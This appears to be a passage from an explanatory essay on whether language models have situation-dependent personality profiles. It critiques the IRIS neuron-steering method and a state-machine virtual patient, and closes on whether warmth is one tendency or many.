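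To measure consistency, Wei and colleagues took four topics with 1,200 questions each and checked whether questions on the same topic formed clusters. They did, but the study used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups that are already labelled. A set of neurons that responded only to words about sport or money would also produce clusters. The analysis therefore shows that similar questions produce similar activations, but it does not measure whether the model's behaviour follows a stable if-then pattern. Testing for such a pattern would require comparing behaviour across split samples, as was done for the children at the camp.

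The steering method IRIS uses the topics to control personality. For a new question, it compares the neurons' activity under the two prompts with the stored patterns for the 30 topics and weights each topic by similarity. It then boosts the neurons linked to the desired trait, giving similar topics more influence, and switches off some of the opposing neurons.

The weights may not do much. IRIS computes them by applying the softmax function, which turns scores into shares of a total, to cosine similarities. If the similarities run from 0.2 to 0.6, the most similar topic gets only

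exp(0.6 − 0.2) ≈ 1.5

times the weight of the least similar one, unless the program rescales them first. The matching is also unreliable. A separate classifier supplied the reference topics, and on one benchmark IRIS had a top-two accuracy of 6.1% for agreeableness, where random choice among 30 topics would give 6.7%. It did better for the other traits, at 13 to 21%.

A judge model scored how strongly the steered replies showed each trait, on a combined scale from 2 to 10. In Llama, IRIS averaged 9.59 on that benchmark, while an older neuron method that ignores topics and a detailed persona prompt both averaged 9.43. On a new benchmark covering all 30 topics, IRIS averaged 9.26, the older method 9.09 and the persona prompt 9.10. Accounting for the situation therefore added less than 0.2 points, though scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement.

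These benchmarks are also a strange test of situational personality, because they reward a high trait score on every question and treat low variance as a sign of stability. For example, an agent that was as extraverted at a funeral as at a party would score very well.

### If-then rules written by hand

A developer who wants an if-then profile can write one instead of looking for it inside the model. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher et al., 2026) does this with a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by explicit rules. The state machine has five levels of warmth and five of dominance, each with its own description, such as a cautious patient who leaves decisions to others. After every user message, the program rates the user's warmth and dominance, chooses the assistant's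 next levels and puts their descriptions into the system prompt.

The chance of moving to each level depends on a weighted sum. The current level has a weight of 0.5, the default level 0.1, the user's estimated personality 0.1, and the probabilities carried over from earlier turns 0.3. With these weights, if a user stays friendly, the carried-over probabilities settle about halfway between the default and the user's personality. A patient that is hostile by default would then spend roughly half of a very long conversation at that level.

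In one study, 40 people tried to arrange an appointment with a virtual patient that began as dominant and uncooperative. On average, the patient became warmer as people treated it kindly. In some longer conversations, it became dominant again when a frustrated user grew more forceful, although it was designed to give way.

Pielage and colleagues attribute these reversals to the random choice of states, but the model that rated the users may also have contributed by misreading messages. On a test set, its dominance ratings differed from the experts' by at least 2.6 points on average, on an 11-point scale. Its warmth ratings differed by only about 1 point with the better of two prompts.

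The study can't show how an ordinary model links traits to situations, because the designers supplied the links. But it does show that a stable if-then profile doesn't require special structure in the weights. If the individual is the weights plus the surrounding software, the patient has a profile, which would probably persist if the model were replaced. Such a system could also help check a test of if-then profiles, since a sound test should recover the rules the designers wrote.

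### One tendency or many responses

A model could have a single tendency toward warmth that it expresses wherever the situation allows. It could also have many separate responses, such as comforting people who grieve and joking with people who joke, that look like a trait only when averaged. Either would give the model a stable average warmth score and could produce if-then profiles.

The steering results suggest that at least part of the mechanism is shared across situations. Zhang and colleagues found their features using one set of situations, and most of those features also changed the model's advice in another set. A method that ignored topics steered Llama nearly as well as one that accounted for them. Neither result shows how much of a model's ordinary behaviour depends on the shared part.

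Other findings point to several mechanisms. The psychologists accepted 138 features, or about 28 per trait, although some may represent the same information in different layers. The openness feature had almost no effect on answers that a persona prompt could change by 21 points. A model may well have both a general tendency towards warmth and many more specific responses, but nobody has yet measured their relative sizes.

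Comparing models would help show whether warmth involves one tendency or several, because a single tendency gives every model an if-then profile of the same shape. A tester could measure warmth in 20 models across 20 kinds of situation and check whether one shape, scaled or reversed, accounts for the part of the interaction between model and situation that recurs in fresh runs. If several shapes recur, warmth must involve more than one tendency.

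The answer would matter to a shop that wants its assistant to be kinder to angry customers. If a single tendency governs the model's warmth, training it on conversations with those customers may also make it more accommodating to suppliers, and the shop could end up paying more for its stock. If warmth toward customers and warmth toward suppliers are separate, the shop may be able to change one without the other, but it would have to test every kind of conversation it cares about.
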